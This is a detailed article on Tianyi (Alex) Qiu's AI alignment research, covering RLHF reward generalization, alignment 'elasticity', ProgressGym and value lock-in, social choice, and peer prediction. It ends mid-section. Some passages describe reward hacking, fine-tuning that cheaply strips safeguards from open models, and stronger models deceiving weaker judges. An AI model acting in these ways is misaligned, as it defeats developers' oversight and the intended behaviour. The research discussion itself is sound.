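# Tianyi (Alex) Qiu: career and research in AI alignment

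## Peking University and the first alignment papers, 2023–2024

Tianyi (Alex) Qiu is a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. He began publishing alignment papers in 2023, as a computer science undergraduate in the PKU-Alignment group at Peking University. In 2024 he was a research intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He later became an AI Safety Fellow at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

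Much of his work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a worry about where it leads. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, and developers use its scores to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. The finished system reflects what its raters preferred at the time.

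One risk Qiu has studied is value lock-in, in which one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change. Its opposite is moral progress, the improvement of a society's moral beliefs and practices over time, such as the abolition of slavery. In a 2024 funding application, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu argued that moral progress could stop if people were surrounded by AI systems that share their present-day values. His first papers were mainly about the training method, and ProgressGym, a 2024 benchmark, was his first experimental work on value lock-in.

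### Education and the PKU-Alignment group

Qiu came to the field from programming contests. In the funding application, he mentions a gold medal in China's National Olympiad in Informatics, without giving the year, and a computer science degree he was then finishing at Peking University. The medal is self-reported, but it is consistent with a thesis on his GitHub account, a statistical analysis of such contests that he wrote for China's 2021 national training team. The country picks its entrants for the International Olympiad in Informatics from that team.

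Qiu's first dated work with PKU-Alignment, a group that formed around Yaodong Yang, is from October 2023. According to *Yaodong Yang*, a Berggruen Institute profile from his 2024–2025 fellowship there, Yang is an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He also led alignment work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan2.

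Much of the group's work was on datasets and training methods for safety. BeaverTails, for instance, is a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), on which Qiu is seventh of thirteen authors, presents a companion dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, labelled with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It includes separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Qiu was also seventh of nine authors on *Aligner* (2024), a method in which a second model corrects the first model's answers. *Stream Aligner* (2025) later refined the method to correct one sentence at a time.

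### The alignment survey

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, October 2023) is a long review of the whole field. It begins with four objectives, abbreviated as RICE: robustness (a system behaves well in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (people can understand its workings), controllability (people can direct and correct it) and ethicality (it respects human moral norms).

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" divides the research into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment covers training. It includes learning from feedback, such as RLHF and methods for supervising tasks that people cannot easily judge, and learning under distribution shift, which means preserving a system's aims in situations unlike those in training. Backward alignment covers gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned, through safety tests and interpretability research, and governing its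 use through governments, companies and third parties.

The survey also classifies alignment failures. In reward hacking, a system scores high on a flawed measure without doing what its designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the measure may be sound, but the system learns a different goal that also fit the training examples. The survey's example is CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level and often ignored the coin once researchers had moved it. Ji and colleagues concede that the two failures can be hard to distinguish. A harmful answer may look like the result of a misgeneralized goal, but if raters rewarded helpfulness above all, they may in fact have scored that answer highly. The survey mentions value lock-in only in passing, listing it with stagnation and extinction among existential risks.

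Qiu is listed second among more than twenty authors and is one of four marked as equal contributors, which supports the statement in his Manifund profile, *Tianyi Alex*, that he "co-led the writing". Zhonghao He, then at the University of Cambridge, was also an author and later became Qiu's closest co-author.

The same profile calls the survey influential "especially in Asia", and Qiu writes in the funding application that it was especially influential in China. Some evidence supports this. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presented a Chinese-language version at China's national conference on computational linguistics, and Peking University's web page *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists the RICE principle among the achievements of Yang's team. But both sources come from the survey's authors or their university, so they show that the survey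 circulated in China but give little indication of how many others there used it.

Independent use of its vocabulary is easier to find. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the division into forward and backward alignment to define its subject, and *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the RICE objectives. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also adopts the two terms, but uses backward alignment to mean changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment, which is much narrower than testing and governance. The paper adds that the distinction is often less strict than the terms suggest.

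### Reward generalization in RLHF

One problem covered in the survey was that reward models tend to learn an incomplete version of what people want. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first paper Qiu led, examined one cause of this. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons but must also score answers that no one compared. How well it does this is called its reward generalization. The paper examined whether the arrangement of the comparisons affects reward generalization, apart from their number.

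The paper lists Qiu as project lead and credits him and three others equally for the technical work. It first came out in 2024 as *Rethinking Information Structures in RLHF*, according to the dblp bibliography page for Tianyi Qiu, which also lists papers by namesakes in biology and engineering. The final version appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to the main computational linguistics conference.

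Qiu and colleagues treat RLHF as an autoencoder, which compresses information and then reconstructs it. They imagine an ideal human who gives each answer y with probability proportional to exp(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's true worth and β is a constant. A rater who compares two answers reports the difference in their worth, with random noise. Fitting the reward model encodes these reports, and reinforcement learning decodes them into a new distribution over answers.

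They prove that this new distribution converges to the ideal human's if the reward model's uncertainty about the difference between any two answers shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and if the reinforcement learning step includes a bonus of the right strength for variety. The remaining question is how fast the uncertainty shrinks.

Qiu and colleagues draw a network in which every possible answer is a node and each human comparison adds an edge between two answers. Other edges come from pre-training, because the model already represents some answers as similar, so a high score for one makes a high score for its neighbour more likely. To judge how much better one answer is than another, the reward model in effect follows a path of edges. In the paper's example, a person rates Python about 10 points above Java and Java about 5 above C, which suggests a gap of 15 between Python and C. Each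 edge adds noise, and the variances add up along the path. They grade a dataset by the average variance of the best path between two random answers.

Qiu and coauthors compare two ways of producing the answers that raters judge. In the usual method, which they call chain-based, the language model writes each answer independently. In the tree-based method, it writes an answer, then returns to a point partway through and continues differently. It repeats this until the answers form a tree whose branches share their opening text. Raters then compare answers from the same tree.

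The derivation sorts all possible answers into M clusters of similar ones. A path travels inside a cluster over similarity edges and leaps to the next cluster over a human comparison. More clusters make the trips inside them shorter, but leave fewer comparisons for each cluster, so a path needs more leaps. Let n be the number of comparisons, and suppose that the average trip inside a cluster shrinks as I·M^(−α), where I is the average trip without any clustering and α lies between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues take this pattern as the mark of a highly diverse task. The best compromise for chain-based data is about n/log n clusters, and the uncertainty is then at most of the order of

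I · (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α · log log n).

For tree-based data the corresponding bound is

I · (log n)^(2α) / n^α.

The first expression contains a factor of log n / log log n for the number of leaps. The second has no such factor and equals the length of a single trip under a somewhat coarser division into n/(log n)² clusters. One interpretation is that answers with a common opening are already related, so comparing two branches gives the model information about all the answers that continue from them.

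Dividing the first bound by the second gives the tree an advantage of (log n)^(1−α) / log log n. The abstract's figure, a reduction of uncertainty by up to log n / log log n, is the limit of this ratio as α approaches zero. This limit grows very slowly with n and is roughly 4.3 for 20,000 comparisons, about the number in the experiments. At α = 0.5, the ratio for the same number of comparisons is only about 1.4. Both values leave out constant factors that the theory does not specify.

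The tree-based bound is better for diverse tasks with scarce preference data. The chain-based bound is better when the noise on the similarity edges becomes negligible, and the two are equal for less diverse tasks. Because these bounds are only upper limits on uncertainty, comparing them suggests that the tree will do better but doesn't prove it.

The experiments used language models with 7 billion parameters and about 20,000 comparisons per task for each arrangement. GPT-4 stood in for the human raters and also judged the results. The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the first model to the second. The starting model is the one before RLHF.

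| Task | Chain-based vs. starting model | Tree-based vs. starting model | Tree-based vs. chain-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

Using GPT-4 in both roles is a suitable way to test how well a reward model learns its rater's preferences, but it does not test human preferences. The mathematics problems have correct answers, so scoring them does not depend on taste. The starting model solved 36% of them. This rose to 41% with direct preference optimization (which uses no separate reward model), 43% with chain-based RLHF and 51% with tree-based RLHF.

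In another test, Qiu and colleagues generated between 4 and 512 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score and fine-tuned on it. With the tree-based reward model, the results kept improving as the number of answers rose, while with the chain-based one they barely changed. The tree also gave raters about 21% less text to read on average, because they could ignore the shared openings, though it made almost no difference for the dialogue summaries. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not test the bound itself, because nobody measured how diverse the three tasks were in the theory's sense.

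Reward generalization was still an open problem after publication. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that existing reward models still failed on unfamiliar prompts and answers. Unlike Qiu, they blamed training that widens the gap between good and bad answers while overlooking the prompt. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) also uses a graph, linking answers that have similar representations in the reward model and spreading scores along the links to reduce variance. The links resemble Qiu's similarity edges, but the method works during reinforcement learning and does not change how the human comparisons are arranged.

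### Language Models Resist Alignment

Improving a reward model helps little if the resulting behaviour does not last. Developers pre-train a language model on vast amounts of text, then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples of good behaviour. By 2024, several teams had found that a little more fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, could undo the effect. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposed that this happens because of "elasticity", a model's tendency under further training to revert to the behaviour it acquired in pre-training.

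Their argument uses the known equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets amounts to compressing them all with one code. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of binary tokens. Because a finite model cannot capture everything, they cut the tree off at a depth that grows with the model's size. They encode what remains with Huffman coding, which gives frequent sequences short codes. They then consider a large dataset for pre-training, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning.

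As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the large dataset improves and its fit to the small one worsens. The second change is faster than the first by a factor of about the ratio of the large dataset's size to the small one's. Pre-training data can outweigh alignment data by orders of magnitude, so the model's fit to the alignment data can worsen orders of magnitude faster than its fit to the pre-training data improves. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, where a pull stretches the softer spring more.

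The proof assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the three datasets as a single training set, so it ignores the order of training, although in practice fine-tuning comes after pre-training. In one posted version of the proof, the fit worsens for both datasets, still about k times as fast for the smaller one. The ratio is therefore better supported than the improved fit to the large dataset.

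Because the theory is so idealised, most of the evidence comes from the experiments. One set tested resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on each of three datasets. They saved a snapshot after each third of the data and collected the snapshots' answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training back toward the pre-trained model gave a lower training loss than training away from it in all 27 comparisons.

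The margins ranged from 0.0002, for Llama2-7B on the question set TruthfulQA, to 0.0961, for Llama3-8B on the Alpaca instruction data (a loss of 0.2268 backward against 0.3229 forward). This design does not rule out that the backward losses were lower simply because the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

The tests of rebound, the return to pre-trained behaviour, are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended lower than those of models with less positive training. After the steep drop, the decline slowed and levelled off. The higher starting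 scores could explain the faster drop, since those models had further to fall, but they make it harder to explain why the models ended lower.

The initial drop grew steeper with model size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pre-training across TinyLlama snapshots at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the effect too. It also appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative examples first, so models revert from whatever fine-tuning has taught them, not only from safety training. The Peking University project site reports the same pattern under several other fine-tuning methods. All of these are open models from 2023 and 2024, and Ji and colleagues did not follow any model through all of its pre-training and alignment.

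The paper warns that if small datasets can reverse alignment, anyone with a copy of an openly released model's parameters could cheaply strip out its safeguards. It describes cleaning the pre-training data as an effective but expensive remedy. The result also bears on lock-in, though the paper does not pursue the point. If behaviour learned in pre-training is this hard to displace, the beliefs and values in the text of the period may be too, and light fine-tuning may not revise them lastingly.

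*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) received a Best Paper award at ACL 2025 in Vienna. Qiu's Foresight Institute biography, *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, lists the award under "Research he led", but the paper marks its first five authors as equal contributors. Qiu is third of ten authors, after Jiaming Ji and Kaile Wang, and Yang is the corresponding author. The paper names no project lead, a title Qiu has on the reward generalization paper.

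## The turn to moral progress and value lock-in, 2023–2024

Qiu had begun planning work on moral progress by the time the alignment survey came out. In his 2024 application to Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, he lists a research agenda that he dates to late 2023 and calls "slightly outdated".

According to *Operationalizing Value Lock-in From Frontier AI Systems*, a second Manifund proposal from about September 2024, Qiu had earlier written two reports on strategy. The first, from 2022, was about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The second, from 2023, was about safety for AI agents built on language models. The proposal also lists talks at Stanford AI Alignment, VAISU and the Concordia AI Summit, but doesn't give their subjects. In both proposals Qiu argues that lock-in matters, but he doesn't say what first drew him to it.

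### The case for working on lock-in

The first proposal dates from mid-2024, shortly after ProgressGym. Qiu starts from the premise that human values have made "huge, continual progress over the past millennium". He thinks the default result of RLHF could be value lock-in through an echo chamber of like-minded AI systems, even if developers repeat the training as opinions change.

Qiu argues that such a lock-in would be premature because people are still confused about consciousness and other basic questions of ethics. It would also be an existential risk as the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined the term, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Qiu expects a permanent lock-in to forfeit most of the future's value and prolong present suffering, making it about as bad as extinction and possibly worse.

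An echo chamber could explain why values change slowly, but it does not explain why they could never change again, as lock-in requires. As evidence that current models pose this danger, Qiu cites their spread into teaching, writing and companionship, and psychological studies in which models changed people's opinions. Those studies support the claim that models influence individuals, but they do not show that a whole society's values would stop changing, let alone permanently.

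Qiu nevertheless calls lock-in a likely and urgent risk, and one of the few existential risks from AI that could arrive before AI transforms society. The second proposal still describes lock-in as an existential risk, but it lists the probability as a key uncertainty, with estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Its planned results include the "validation or refutation" of the risk. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) later tested part of the mechanism.

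Qiu considered the problem neglected. He counted fewer than three people in the AI safety community, including himself, who worked on it full-time, and he knew of nobody outside the community who was seriously trying to solve it. The second proposal puts the number at fewer than five. Both figures are personal estimates.

Finally, he claims that the problem is plausibly tractable, because even an imperfect method for moral progress would be enough if it did better than lock-in. He sees the use of language models in psychotherapy and in talking people out of conspiracy theories as a hopeful sign that they can support deep reflection. But the same examples show that models can change people's minds, which is also the source of the danger.

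Qiu credits several earlier authors, some by first name only. He writes that in mid-2022 "Dan" considered the problem important and neglected but not tractable. This matches *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), which gave automated moral philosophy the top rating for importance and neglect and the lowest for tractability, and listed "Nothing" under current research. "Micah" is almost certainly Micah Carroll of Berkeley, whose 2024 paper on changing and influenceable preferences Qiu calls a good first step.

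Qiu proposed three routes to a solution:

- algorithms that keep moving a model's values forward throughout its life;
- AI systems that reason about moral philosophy themselves, or question people in the manner of Socrates so that they think harder about their own views;
- a new basis for alignment that has moral progress built in, so that with enough computing power it would converge on "perfect moral progress".

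Only the first had any experiments behind it. Qiu wanted about $10,000 for computing, plus amounts that depended on scale for contests, coordinating researchers and experiments with human subjects. The main ways he thought the project could fail were choosing the wrong technical path and building something that the leading AI companies ignored. Manifund lists the proposal as not funded, with $0 raised. Qiu had written that the work would continue with or without funding.

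### How ProgressGym works

The proposal's main finished product was *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of data, models and tests. The paper uses the term "progress alignment" for methods that learn how moral progress happens and carry it forward, instead of copying present values. Qiu led the project and shared the technical work equally with Yang Zhang. The paper came out in June 2024 and was a Spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers, in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The name *ProgressGym* alludes to OpenAI Gym, a collection of shared test environments. In slides for a talk on the project, the PKU-Alignment team argued that progress alignment needed something similar.

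Qiu and colleagues treat alignment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. The hidden state is what people currently value. The AI system takes an action, such as asking a question, and receives an observation, such as an answer. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the AI's action, and a utility function scores the whole sequence. Because the next state depends partly on the AI's action, the AI can change the values it later learns from. Ordinary RLHF treats preferences as fixed.

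Each step in ProgressGym stands for a century, from the 13th to the 21st. Language models trained on historical texts represent people from those centuries. The texts total 38 GB and date from 1221 to 2022. In the final version of the paper, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues list four sources: Project Gutenberg, the Internet Archive, Early English Books Online and Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents. The sources' document counts and average lengths imply that Pile of Law supplies more than two thirds of the text. All the text from before 1473 comes from Project Gutenberg, and all the text from after 2011 comes from Pile of Law.

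For each century, the team continued the pre-training of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's texts, which gave 18 historical models. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had picked as timeless and morally neutral. When asked about God and the king, the larger 13th-century model answered that God is the ultimate authority and that the king must uphold his laws, while the 21st-century model answered that it depends on the culture and religion.

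To compare models, Qiu and colleagues describe each one with 19 numbers. Ten concern moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not break your promises". Five measure regard for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and four measure traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews. The numbers come from the model's answers to 5,104 questions, asked in several wordings.

The benchmark then compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Suppose there were only two dimensions, authority and fairness, and one model scored (0.8, 0.6) and another (0.6, 0.8). Both lists have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though the models rank the two values in opposite order. ProgressGym builds the entries from probabilities, which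 are never negative, so a high similarity is easy to reach and is weak evidence of a close match.

There are three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the AI system learns from each century's preferences in turn, and its score is its similarity to that century's model, added up over the steps. A perfect score is 8.
- In PG-Predict, it learns from the same preferences but gets more credit for resembling later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
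- In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences a simulated human. At each step the benchmark fine-tunes the human model on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers. The score, again out of 45, measures how close the simulated human comes to later centuries.

To give extra credit for later centuries, the scorer finds the model's highest similarity to each century or any later one, then adds up the results. If a model's similarities to three successive centuries are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. With the same numbers in reverse order, it is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4.

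PG-Coevolve comes closest to modeling lock-in, but its implementation may not simulate the full feedback loop between human and AI. In the pseudocode that Qiu and colleagues published, the AI learns at each step from the original historical models, not from the simulated human it has already influenced.

### Following and predicting values

Qiu and colleagues tried two families of algorithms. Lifelong alignment reapplies ordinary RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO) in each century, using that century's preferences. Extrapolative alignment estimates future preferences from the trend so far and trains on the estimate. For example, if the 17th-century model prefers answer B (recorded as −1) and the 18th-century model prefers answer A (+1), a straight line through the two values gives +3 for the 19th century. The method then includes that pair of answers three times in the training data,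 with a limit of five copies.

Both families have an iterative version, which continues from the previous century's aligned model, and an independent version, which starts over for each century. The team ran everything on the 8-billion-parameter models to reduce computing costs. In the table, "Failed" means training had damaged the model too badly to finish the test, and a dash means the team skipped the run.

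| Algorithm | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO | PG-Coevolve, RLHF | PG-Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | – | – |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | – | – |
| First-order extrapolation, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | Failed | 36.54 |
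| Second-order extrapolation, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | – | – |
| Second-order extrapolation, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | Failed | 38.96 |

With DPO, extrapolation did not help on PG-Predict, the task designed to reward predicting the future. Lifelong alignment beat both kinds of extrapolation, and the second-order kind came last. The differences are small, though, and the table has no margins of error and no score for a model without alignment training.

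Second-order extrapolation came first on PG-Follow and PG-Predict with RLHF, and narrowly on PG-Coevolve overall. But the RLHF scores depend heavily on which models could still follow instructions after training. Repeated rounds could destroy that ability, and PG-Follow and PG-Predict scored a century without usable answers as zero. Qiu and colleagues attribute the second-order method's lead on PG-Follow to its stability.

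The paper also suggests that the poor results of first-order extrapolation hint at how complicated moral progress is, but a problem in the mathematics makes this hard to accept. The theorem describes the first-order method as continuing a straight line, while the defining equation sets the difference between the last observation and the next one to zero. This repeats present preferences and makes the method identical to lifelong alignment. If the code follows the equation, the gap between 3.58 and 0.58 on PG-Follow is only noise between runs. The paper describes the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive", and the table does not support a stronger reading.

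### Can history measure moral progress?

PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve reward closeness to the values of later centuries, so they treat later values as better. Qiu and colleagues reply that their approach is "strictly value-neutral" and assumes no direction of moral progress in advance. It is neutral in that the team did not choose which values count as progress, but if a century had grown crueller, a system that anticipated the change would still have gained points.

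The series also ends with the 21st century, so the benchmark's highest standard is the present-day values that Qiu does not want to lock in. The tasks are easier to defend as tests of whether a method can forecast moral change, whatever its direction. That is useful, but less than the "measure of progress" that the paper claims. Below the summary of *ProgressGym* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, one reader asked, "Moral progress? Or moral decay?" The PKU-Alignment slides add "but what exactly?" after defining the reward as some measure of moral progress.

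The corpus is a narrow sample of history, with English accounting for 99.94% of the documents. Qiu and colleagues name limited cultural diversity as a main limitation and explain that mixing cultures creates statistical difficulties, which they planned to work on. They also concede that the changing mix of sources could bias the results. Comparing the 14th century with the 21st partly means comparing old books with legal documents. Still, the team's analysis of the texts found a plausible pattern, with religion peaking in the 16th century and dropping sharply after the 17th, so the corpus does reflect some historical change.

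Whether the models absorbed that signal is less certain. Llama 3 was trained on vast amounts of modern text before it was trained on any of the historical material. The cleaning added more modern influence, because the team used Mistral-7B, another present-day model, to correct the texts and translate old English into modern English. Ji, Qiu and others found in the same year that models tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training, which is another reason to doubt that training on old books would replace modern values.

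In the team's checks, worldviews mostly became less similar as the gap between centuries widened, but scores for moral foundations such as fairness and loyalty stayed close throughout. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that some basic morality has been stable for centuries, but leftover modern values in every model would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the models have a "limited ability" to reflect historical trends, and they later trained a second set and compared it with an unmodified Llama 3 model.

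The authors call it a foundational limitation that extrapolation can only strengthen or weaken ideas already in the data. New moral concepts seem to have driven much of past progress, and extrapolation cannot produce them. An appendix therefore outlines a "reasoning-driven" alternative, in which AI systems help with moral philosophy. The PKU-Alignment slides link this approach to coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The team considered learning from data more objective and reflection more powerful, and hoped to combine them, but did not yet know how to make reflection a continual process.

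Two years earlier, Woodside and Hendrycks had rated this research area the least tractable. One criticism they listed was that nobody would trust a work of moral philosophy written by a machine, even if it contained real progress.

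## Research at UC Berkeley, from 2024

In his 2024 Manifund proposal, Qiu wrote that he would be a research intern at CHAI until September, on a stipend from the centre, while he finished his degree. A CHAI notice from 12 November, *Representative Social Choice* (2024), still describes him as an intern, so he may have stayed longer than planned. A paper he published in 2026 also lists CHAI as his affiliation, but that may only reflect where he did the work. Neither the paper nor his later Foresight Institute biography mentions another post at Berkeley.

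His two main papers from this period are about learning from limited feedback. *Representative Social Choice* covers decisions based on a small sample of people's preferences, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* covers answers too hard for a supervisor to check.

### Representative Social Choice

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its standard models assume that everyone ranks every option. In *Representative Social Choice* (2024), Qiu considered cases with too many people and issues to collect every ranking, such as juries, legislatures and AI alignment. In RLHF, for example, raters see only a small share of the prompts that a model will face.

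Qiu is the only author of *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which he presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on pluralistic alignment, a field concerned with AI for people with differing values. The workshop's poster listing has an earlier title, *Towards Representative Social Choice Using Statistical Learning Theory*. According to his Foresight biography, the paper won the workshop's Best Paper Award. The conference website lists it as a contributed talk, which fits the award but does not confirm it, and CHAI's notice mentions only that the workshop accepted the paper.

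In Qiu's framework, each item in a sample pairs a randomly drawn issue with one person's ranking of its possible outcomes, also drawn at random. More important issues are more likely to be drawn. A decision rule then uses the sample to choose a "profile", which sets an outcome for every issue, including those not in the sample. The rule can choose only from a fixed set of candidate profiles. For a language model, these are the behaviours that training can produce.

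Qiu's positive result is simplest for yes-or-no issues. He scores a profile by the share of the population that agrees with it, averaged over the issues, and studies a majority rule that picks the candidate profile matching the most votes in the sample. With enough candidates, the rule may overfit by picking one that matches the sample by luck but matches the population badly.

The VC dimension, a standard quantity in learning theory, measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates include every possible combination of yes and no answers. With three issues and all eight combinations available, it is 3. If the only candidates are "yes to everything" and "no to everything", it is 1.

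Call the VC dimension d. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population if the number of pairs is at least

(c/ε²) · d · (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant. The winner is then at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, since the sample may overrate the winner by ε and underrate the best candidate by ε. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many pairs. The theorem gives no value for c, so it does not tell developers how many comparisons to collect. Qiu himself describes this part of the paper as mainly conceptual, because the techniques are well known in other fields.

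The guarantee holds only if raters are drawn at random from the population that the model should represent. If a company hires raters from a narrow group, more comparisons will only bring the model closer to that group's values.

The guarantee also does little to protect minorities. If 60% of people answer yes on every issue and the other 40% answer no, a profile of all yeses gets the highest possible score, 0.6, although the same 40% lose every time. The sample cannot show that the same people keep losing, because each pair records one person's view of one issue.

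The negative result extends Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, on which the field was founded. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet three conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too;
- the group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two;
- no single person dictates the result.

Qiu requires the first two conditions to hold with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The third holds automatically because his rules do not distinguish between people. He also requires the rule to settle on an order for A and B whenever the population is not evenly split between them.

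If every combination of rankings is a candidate, no rule can meet all these conditions. Qiu proves this by dividing the population into an odd number of equal, unanimous blocs, so that no vote can tie. With a large enough sample, the rule becomes as predictable as an election in which each bloc is a single voter, and Arrow's theorem applies.

In practice, some combinations are usually unavailable, so Qiu looked for the structure that causes the conflict. For each issue, he draws an arrow from outcome u to outcome v if, in any candidate that ranks v above u, swapping the two produces another candidate. The conditions conflict whenever the arrows for some issue form a loop through at least three outcomes.

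His example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for each of three defendants. The first two are charged with burglaries of $5,000 and $50,000, and the third with an unrelated fraud. The jury considers it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one. It can therefore always become more lenient toward the first defendant but not always harsher, so the arrows for that case point one way and form no loop. The fraud case has no such constraint, so all six rankings are available, the arrows run in both directions and the conflict returns. Qiu shows that some loop-free sets of candidates avoid the conflict, but leaves open whether all do.

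He suggests that language models have similar constraints, because habits from pre-training, such as a preference for default outcomes, limit what alignment can produce. He concedes that these habits are less clear-cut than a jury's rules. The paper has no experiments, and its impossibility result does not apply to a single choice between two answers, the usual form of preference data. The result becomes relevant when developers want a consistent ranking of three or more answers.

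### How peer prediction works

*Representative Social Choice* did not examine whether people would have a reason to report their preferences honestly, but Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) studied honest reporting by language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Qiu had praised the work on changing preferences by Micah Carroll, a Berkeley researcher, in the Manifund proposal. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Cameron Allen is a postdoctoral researcher who works with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and specialises mainly in reinforcement learning and planning. ML Anthology's *Qiu, Tianyi Alex* lists the paper under ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

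Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. This becomes unreliable when the judge is the weaker model, because the stronger one may be able to deceive it. Peer prediction, a method first developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers, without judging whether it is right.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

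log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses ln 2, or about 0.69. Participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average as a source. Targets earn nothing, but they have a reason to answer well because they do not know which role they have. The method can also reward experts for accurate probabilities, though the experiments did not do this.

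Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the other way round. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For an expert with perfectly consistent probabilities, however, the score is the same in both directions, because it equals the logarithm of Pr(both answers) / (Pr(source's answer) × Pr(target's answer)), which stays the same when the two answers are swapped. A difference between two participants must therefore come from their rounds with others or from inconsistencies in a real model's estimates. The theory gives participants a reason to be honest, but only experiments can show whether better participants score higher.

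### The two theorems

The first theorem, which comes from earlier work on peer prediction, assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of honest answers is. Under this assumption, no participant or expert can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

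Another equilibrium may be rewarded equally, though. If every participant swapped yes and no, and the experts knew it, the participants' answers would predict one another just as accurately. An answer here counts as honest if the participant believes it, even if it is wrong.

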